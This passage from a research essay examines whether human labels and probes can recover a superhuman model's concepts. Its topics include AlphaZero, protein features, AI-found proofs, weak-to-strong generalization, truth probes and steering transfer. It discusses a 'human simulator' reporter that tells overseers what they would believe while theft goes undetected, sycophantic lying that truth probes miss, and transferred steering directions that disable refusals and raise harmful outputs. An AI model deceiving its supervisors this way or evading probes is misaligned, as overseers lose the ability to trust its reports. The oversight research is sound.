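One player apparently didn't learn another concept, which involved building up space and activity while behind in material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards. With so few puzzles, this could be bad luck as easily as a failure to learn. The study is reasonable evidence that top players can absorb some of AlphaZero's preferences from a few examples, but it can't show which concepts they learned.

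### New concepts and new weights

Schut and colleagues use the term "super-human knowledge" both for concepts that people lack and for new ways of reasoning with concepts they have. The difference matters a great deal for whether human labels can cover what a system knows. Suppose that players score a position by adding its material to 0.2 times its space, while AlphaZero multiplies space by 0.5. A plan that sacrifices one pawn for three units of space scores −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 for the players and −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 for AlphaZero. The players would reject the plan and AlphaZero would choose it, although both use the same two concepts. Anyone who learned AlphaZero's weight for space would understand why.

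Most of the study's examples look like this. AlphaZero put less weight on material than the grandmasters did and more on space and active pieces, and it switched readily between the two sides of the board. When the researchers linked their extracted concepts to familiar ones, the concept with the bishop manoeuvre was most strongly related to space and recapturing. The one the player apparently failed to learn was related positively to active rooks and negatively to king safety. Human players often follow rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that may stop them from considering such plans.

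Grandmasters and AlphaZero may sometimes choose different moves for reasons other than knowledge. People tire and have limited time, so they often simplify a winning position or avoid one in which a mistake is likely. AlphaZero's training didn't penalise slow wins, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will play as well as it does. A grandmaster who rejects its move may understand the plan and have good reasons for choosing something easier to play.

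A new set of weights can still be hard to grasp. The right weight for space might vary between positions according to a rule too complicated for people to use, and they would then lack that rule. Researchers could measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is of this kind by trying to reconstruct each extracted direction from directions for human concepts and seeing what remains. The novelty filter instead compared directions with those from human games, so it can't separate new concepts from unusual mixtures of old ones.

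### Protein features without a label

Biology is another place to look for concepts that people lack, because its databases record what experts have already named. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to one such model, ESM-2, and compared the resulting features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations. Many features matched binding sites, structural patterns or other known concepts. A version of the model with random weights produced no such matches, though it had hundreds of features for individual amino acids.

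A feature that matches nothing in the database may still represent a concept scientists already know. One group of features had no Swiss-Prot label, but the researchers recognised by inspection that it responded to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Other unmatched features could be noise, arbitrary fragments of known concepts or real discoveries, and a missing label isn't enough to tell which.

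When AI models write the descriptions, the gap between what a model represents and what people can label seems to disappear. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on a newer protein model. A team of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of every feature and sorted the features into 14 categories. Eleven familiar categories, such as ligand-binding sites and structural motifs, contain 16,113 of the features, or about 98 per cent.

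This would strongly support the coverage claim if the descriptions were all correct and complete, but "structural motif" is broad enough to include a motif that no biologist has noticed. Gerasimov and colleagues' test on random weights also showed that a convincing description proves little. A better test is whether a biologist who has read the description can predict which new proteins will activate the feature.

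### New words for machine concepts

If a model has a concept that people lack, existing words may describe it badly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, both for human concepts that people want to teach to machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. Each word should be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

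Researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the behaviour the word should produce. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controlled the length of the model's answers and another that made them more varied.

A follow-up paper from the same year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this for other concepts, including flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers asked the model to explain what each new word meant. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations included what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that had a similar effect on the model although people would see no connection in meaning.

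These experiments mostly started from concepts that people could already name, so they show that a new word can steer a model but not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from it. The machine-only synonyms also reveal a weakness in the test, since an explanation can have the right effect on the model and still mislead a human reader. A word for one of AlphaZero's plans would make the plan easier to discuss, but players would still have to study positions to learn what the word meant.

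### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematics offers the clearest examples of knowledge that people can check before they can explain it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

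There was no written version of the proof for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke. The actual length was about 60,000 pages.

Mathematicians could nevertheless establish within a day that the proof was correct. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and had two independent programs check the logic. The theorems depended on 1,484,729 declarations (named definitions and intermediate results), but nobody needed to understand them to verify the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

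People still had to understand what the proof was supposed to prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the questions that Buzzard recommends asking about any such proof, including whether the formal statement matches the informal one. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's mathematical library already contained a short statement of it in terms mathematicians know. People can leave the checking of an argument to a machine only if they understand its conclusion. The owners of the diamond would also need to know what "the diamond is in the vault" means in the system's terms before they could rely on a proof of it.

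Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with 300,000. The shorter version proves the same five theorems and is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the length of the first proof was a poor measure of how much people would have to learn.

### What mathematicians understand so far

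By early December, mathematicians understood the outline of the Riemann proof better than its core. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate shows that a certain sum over the primes stays below a bound throughout long stretches of the number line. Standard methods show that the sum would exceed this bound if the hypothesis were false. A symmetry then completes the argument.

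The estimate is the difficult part. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, with help from several AI models, that derives the Riemann hypothesis from a similar central inequality. As of 22 November, the guide had reduced this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proved none of them outright, although the Lean proof of the theorem is complete. There is strong interest in closing the gap between the guide and the Lean proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians filling a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

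Experts made faster progress with an earlier AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but has most of the same consequences. Number theorists had unpacked the argument by the time Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the result. The proof revealed unsuspected connections between old concepts, though they had expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who both worked on understanding the proof, had pioneered some of its techniques, which must have helped.

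People came to understand other AI results fairly quickly. Scott Aaronson announced in November 2026 that human experts had gone through and understood an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, ranks three results by how well people have "digested" them. A human-readable proof about the equations of fluid flow comes first, and the Riemann proof comes last.

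The Riemann proof may also turn out to combine familiar ideas. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador isn't a mathematician, but Torres cites a similar impression from the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If this is right, the proof resembles AlphaZero's plans in that its novelty lies in how it combines known concepts.

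That is encouraging for coverage, but Lean guarantees part of it. Every definition in a Lean proof reduces to definitions and axioms that people wrote, so human concepts can always describe the proof in principle, though the description may be no more helpful than describing a tree molecule by molecule. Coverage helps a supervisor only if the description is short enough to follow, and mathematicians have not yet found such a description of the central estimate.

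Some philosophers think this leaves the work unfinished. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. The disagreement over the word "proof" doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but they are right that something is missing. A certificate settles one statement without giving people the understanding that would help them judge the next. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that proofs used to be a good sign that somebody understood the subject, but they no longer are, because machines can produce them without that understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well.

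### What a proof reveals about the model

A mathematician who understood every line of an AI model's proof would still know little about the concepts inside the model. A proof gives reasons for believing a theorem, but it leaves out the failed attempts and whatever made the model try one step before another.

People can verify an AI's result without learning what led the AI to it, as the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. The conjecture held that a map made of polynomials must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. A counterexample is a list of polynomials, so anyone can calculate the determinant and look for two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very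 unlikely to find it. Something in the model must have guided the search towards those polynomials, but people can't tell what it was from the polynomials alone.

A readable explanation may not match the formal proof that accompanies it. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that compared the written and Lean versions of a proof OpenAI had announced about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and found that the two don't match. If two public versions of one result can contain different arguments, neither is a reliable record of the model's internal reasoning.

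When mathematicians study an AI result, they usually study what the model wrote. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which Claude wrote up a new result about the Riemann zeta function, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand how it related to existing mathematics. This is a good way to learn mathematics, but to learn which concepts the model used, researchers would have to examine its activations while it worked, as Schut and colleagues did for AlphaZero's search.

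### Learning a concept before labelling with it

Even when a concept is learnable, people can't use it as a label until someone has learned it. After studying AlphaZero's examples, four of the world's best chess players still disagreed with it in more than half of the puzzles. More practice might have helped, but at that point a researcher couldn't have relied on their judgements to label AlphaZero's concepts. Torres reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof, whereas a supervisor may have to approve or reject a plan within days.

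People who learn a concept from a model can also learn its mistakes, so their labels can't be used as an independent check on the model. Someone who learned which groups of stones are safe in Go only by studying KataGo's evaluations would learn that large rings are safe, and their labels would agree with KataGo's in the positions where it is wrong. More study of those evaluations would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate.

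People who learn a concept from a model need a way to find out when the model is wrong. A Go player can test the claim that a group of stones will survive by playing the position out, and a mathematician can check a proof in Lean. For a claim such as "this plan will do no lasting harm", there may be no comparable test until the harm has occurred. People could then understand the model's concept but have only the model's output as evidence that it applies.

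## From a concept the model has to a concept that labels can elicit

Step 6 is the claim that human labels can pick out a concept a model already has. Picking out "dog" is easy, because people can label thousands of photographs with hardly any mistakes. Supervisors of a superhuman system would have labels that are sometimes wrong and cover only the cases people can judge. Whether those labels pick out the intended concept depends on whether anything else in the model fits them equally well.

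### Measuring what weak labels recover

The best-known evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, in whose experiments a large student model learned from the labels of a small supervisor. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

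*PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

The results varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, PGR rose with the size of both models and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were similar in size. When the models predicted which chatbot answers people prefer, PGR almost never exceeded 0.2. That is discouraging because this task is the closest to how developers train models on human feedback.

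Burns and colleagues improved some of these results, though no method worked on every task. On the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess, they got better results with a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling puzzles for the next.

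People supervising a superhuman model couldn't calculate its PGR, because measuring the ceiling requires correct labels. A model can also have a high PGR and still fail seriously. Suppose the diamond's owners mislabel 21 per cent of cases, 20 per cent through random error and 1 per cent because a thief has faked the footage. A student that corrects the random errors but copies the others is right 99 per cent of the time. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, its PGR is 20/21, or about 0.95, yet it misses every theft with faked footage.

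### Salience and the structure of errors

Burns and colleagues conjecture that weak labels work when the intended concept is already salient to the strong model, meaning roughly that the model represents it prominently enough that training can easily elicit it. They don't define salience exactly, but they tested the idea on chatbot preferences. Before training the strong model on the weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This should make the qualities of chatbot answers more salient to the model, and it raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

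A student can also beat its supervisor if the supervisor's errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples and the student can still learn the correct rule. Burns and colleagues tested this with probes on a science quiz. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When equally accurate labels came from a weaker probe whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on them. PGR therefore depends on how hard the supervisor's errors are to learn as well as on what the student already represents.

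Theorists have since tried to work out when weak labels are enough. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of concepts and prove that, in their setting, a student trained directly on a biased supervisor's labels retains some of the bias. They propose putting some of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt and having the strong model answer the questions again. In one example, a small model answers in the style of a pirate, as intended, but says John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 picks up the style from such examples and correctly names Paul Newman. The proof that this works assumes the intended concept is already in the strong model's mixture.

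Much of the theory published in 2025 kept the student's features fixed or left out the details of training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a network whose features change over many training steps. It assumes that earlier training has narrowed the target feature down to a small subspace, but that the network doesn't yet have the exact direction. The paper proves that weak labels can then bring the network's units into line with that direction. The number of examples needed grows as *s*^1.5, where *s* is the dimension of the subspace, however many dimensions the input has. With 10,000 input dimensions and a subspace of 100, *s*^1.5 is 1,000. Without knowledge of the subspace, the number would have to grow at least in proportion to 10,000. (These figures compare rates of growth and leave out constants and logarithms.)

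The theorem explains how a student can learn a concept efficiently without losing its other abilities, but it assumes that the student already has the right subspace, which is most of what the elicitation reading needs. The accompanying experiments use artificial data, so they can't show whether real models meet this condition for concepts such as tampering. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student will find the direction more accurately than its teacher did.

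### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues say their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model, partly because future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors' errors. A model trained on much of what people have written will be good at predicting what people say, including when they are wrong. GPT-4's training did much less to teach it the errors a small language model makes on a science quiz.

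In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. This may be only because one model's mistakes are hard for another to learn. To make imitation easy, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

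This is an extreme test, because no real model would have its supervisor's answer in every prompt. But the student and the questions were otherwise the same, so the student presumably contained as much information about the correct answers as before. Adding the supervisor's answers made a competing rule, "repeat the supervisor's answer", very easy to learn. A concept can therefore be salient enough for labels to elicit it in one setting but not in another.

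### Abilities that never appeared in the training data

The other worry is that GPT-4's training text probably included many of the tasks. Burns and colleagues expect abilities that don't appear in training text to be harder to elicit.

They tested this with image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which learn from photographs without labels. They kept the DINO models' weights fixed and trained linear probes on their activations, using AlexNet's guesses about 40,000 photographs as labels.

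| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, although neither had seen a classification label in its earlier training. Weak labels can therefore elicit a distinction that nobody has shown the model how to make. This answers part of the worry, but people can recognise the categories, such as dog breeds, in photographs, so the experiment doesn't test whether labels can elicit knowledge that people lack. The stronger student also recovered a smaller share of its gap. That would be a bad trend for supervisors, but two students are too few to establish one.

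### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues had described the problem of imitation two years earlier, in the diamond example. The owners add a second output, the reporter, to the system that guards the vault. They train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using only situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

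Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude from them.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
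| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Labels for situations like the first two can't separate the reporters, and adding cases that the owners get wrong makes training favour the human simulator. If 10 of 1,000 training examples have faked footage and the owners label them "there", the direct translator contradicts ten labels and the human simulator contradicts none.

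Convergence doesn't show which of two concepts a probe has found. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the owners would say that the diamond is in the vault" are both useful concepts for any system that predicts vaults and people, so two systems from different developers could well have a direction for each. A probe trained on one system might then transfer perfectly to the other, whichever concept it had found.

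Models already share something similar to the human simulator's concept. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one set of features to represent both a Llama model and a Qwen model, then used it to translate Llama's direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, into one for Qwen. Adding the translated direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen behave much as Llama did with the original. Flattering a user and simulating a supervisor's judgement both require the model to represent what somebody else believes, though they aren't the same task.

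Adding a second training criterion, such as simplicity, to favour the direct translator can't guarantee an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") argues against proposals of this kind by considering the worst case. For example, a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so one could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating. Because these are worst-case arguments, they don't show that training would usually produce a dishonest reporter.

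### Directions for truth

If supervisors could tell from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true, they could check its claims on many subjects. Researchers have trained probes on activations from true and false statements to look for a "truth direction" that separates the two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, but that more capable models have stronger ones, particularly when statements contain negation. Probes trained on simple statements also worked when the models were answering questions.

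*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) later found that truth directions are less general than they had seemed. They emerged in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning, and worked better at some levels of difficulty than others. Simply instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction and how well it generalised.

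Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested cases in which truth and a person's expectations come apart. They first trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind and generalised well to the other four. They then tried two kinds of lying:

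- In sycophantic lying, the model answers a science or mathematics question, then changes its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers a different one.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and the researchers count true ones as lies.

The probes failed almost completely on both, scoring about 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A supervisor who had checked a truth probe on all five kinds of truth would have had good reason to trust it, but the probe would have missed a model telling an expert what the expert already believed. This case resembles the third row of the table, where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree.

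Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one topic finds a mixture of them. This is evidence for retention, because the distinction is present and a linear probe can read it. But the general direction can't just be literal truth, since true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted examples. It may be closer to "honest, given what the prompt asked for". That concept could be useful for supervision, but most people would have thought they were labelling a different one.

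The training that turns a language model into a chatbot also lowered the probes' scores. In the original versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The chat versions are the ones people use and supervise, so a probe that works before this training needs to be tested again afterwards.

### Carrying directions from small models to large ones

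Supervisors might avoid some of these problems by studying a concept in a small model that they understand well, and then carrying it over to a stronger one. The usual method is to run the same text through both models and fit a linear map *A* and a constant *p* so that

*f_large(x) ≈ A f_small(x) + p*

Researchers then apply the map to a direction from the small model. They test the mapped direction by adding it to the large model's activations as it runs and seeing how the output changes, a method called steering.

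Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred directions from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion. A direction that stops the small model from refusing harmful requests had much the same effect in the large model as one found in that model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar success transferring directions from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

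Such maps also work between model families. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred directions for eleven concepts among two Llama models and a Qwen model. A direction for harmfulness raised Llama 2's share of harmful outputs from 0 to 96 per cent, whether the direction came from Llama 2 or from another model. A map fitted on text about one concept also worked for others, which suggests that the models share more than a few isolated directions.

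But a transferred direction can match the model's own simply because neither has much effect. In the same experiments, Llama 2's own direction for sycophancy raised the probability of sycophantic answers from 69.2 to 70.1 per cent, and a transferred one raised it to 70.2 per cent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from Agarwal, who tested all 20 pairings of five models. Transferred directions had a success rate of 71.0 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for the models' own directions and 65.7 per cent for the baseline, but the advantage of transfer was not statistically significant.

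*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covered a much larger difference in model size. Vitenko found a direction in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters that makes the model continue with a mathematics problem instead of stopping to check its work. After he adjusted its strength for each model, the direction shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen models by 30 to 35 per cent, including one with 235 billion parameters. It also lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size, and it didn't separate necessary checks from unnecessary ones.

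### Directions that change what a model does

Most comparisons of models measure which inputs the models represent alike. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how representations affect outputs. For each word, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. They then fitted a rotation between two language models from different families, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others. Steering the receiving model with a rotated direction changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as steering it with its own direction, with a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers. The best linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85.

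This suggests that models share much of how they use concepts, at least those with common one-word names. A direction leading from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only Llama model also worked inside a model that processes images. When Murphy and Brostow added it to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model identified an elephant in that half alone. The method worked 92 per cent of the time in tests with directions from four language models and various pairs of objects.

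Similarity between language models rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is no rising trend to extend to superhuman models. Transfer was also much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. A rotated direction had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and about two-thirds of that effect was common to related categories. Such a direction mostly conveys something like "a kind of dog" rather than a particular breed.

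Transfer doesn't remove the ambiguity between the two reporters either. Suppose the small model can't detect faked footage. Its direction for "the diamond is there" was right in all the cases it could judge, but in those cases the large model's directions for the diamond and for the owners' opinion agree. The small model therefore can't be used to determine which of the two is the right counterpart. Finding a better direction would require labelled examples of faked footage in the large model, which the supervisors already needed before they tried transfer.

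### What step 6 needs besides the concept

Labels can elicit a concept only if the model has it in a form that is simple to read out. Burns and colleagues found that linear probes on the last layer, trained on correct labels, averaged 72 per cent accuracy on a set of language tasks, while retraining the whole model on the same labels reached 82 per cent. The answers were therefore only partly available to a simple probe. But when they first retrained the model on weak labels, which contain errors, a new probe trained on correct labels reached 78 per cent, so the flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to read out.

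The concept must also be more salient than other concepts that fit the labels. A probe trained on correct labels can show that a concept is readable, but it can't show that training on flawed labels would elicit that concept rather than a rule such as "repeat the supervisor's answer". For a superhuman model that predicts people well, supervisors would need to test this with errors made by humans, not by a small language model.

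People must also be able to supply labels that separate the concept from its rivals. The owners could stage thefts with faked footage and label them correctly, because they would know what they had done with the diamond. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, since adding the two kinds of lying to the training data was enough to produce a probe that detected them. But the owners can stage only tampering that they can think of and carry out. The system might find other methods, and a probe trained on the staged ones might miss them.

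The last condition is that the model uses the concept in its decisions, and a good probe doesn't establish this. Suppose two units in a network carry the same background noise *n*, so that their activations are (1 + *n*, *n*) for true statements and (*n*, *n*) for false ones. The best probe for truth subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise and gives exactly 1 or 0. But to turn the activations for a false statement into those for a true one, a researcher should add 1 to the first unit and leave the second alone. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second unit, which carries only noise.

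Real models show the same difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions that separate questions a model will answer correctly from those it will decline or get wrong. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference between the two groups' average activations than the best directions for reading were. Ying and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they steered a model along directions for particular kinds of truth, which made it more confident in correct answers, and along a general truth direction, which made its performance slightly worse even though a probe could read that direction on every dataset. Similarly, Murphy and Brostow found that newer DINO models resemble language models in their activations but apparently not in the directions that affect outputs.

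How much this matters depends on what the supervisors want to do. An accurate probe is enough to reject plans that would lose the diamond, even if the system doesn't use what the probe reads and chooses plans by how the footage will look. To find out whether the system is protecting the diamond or only how it looks in the footage, the supervisors have to change the activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether the system chooses a different plan.
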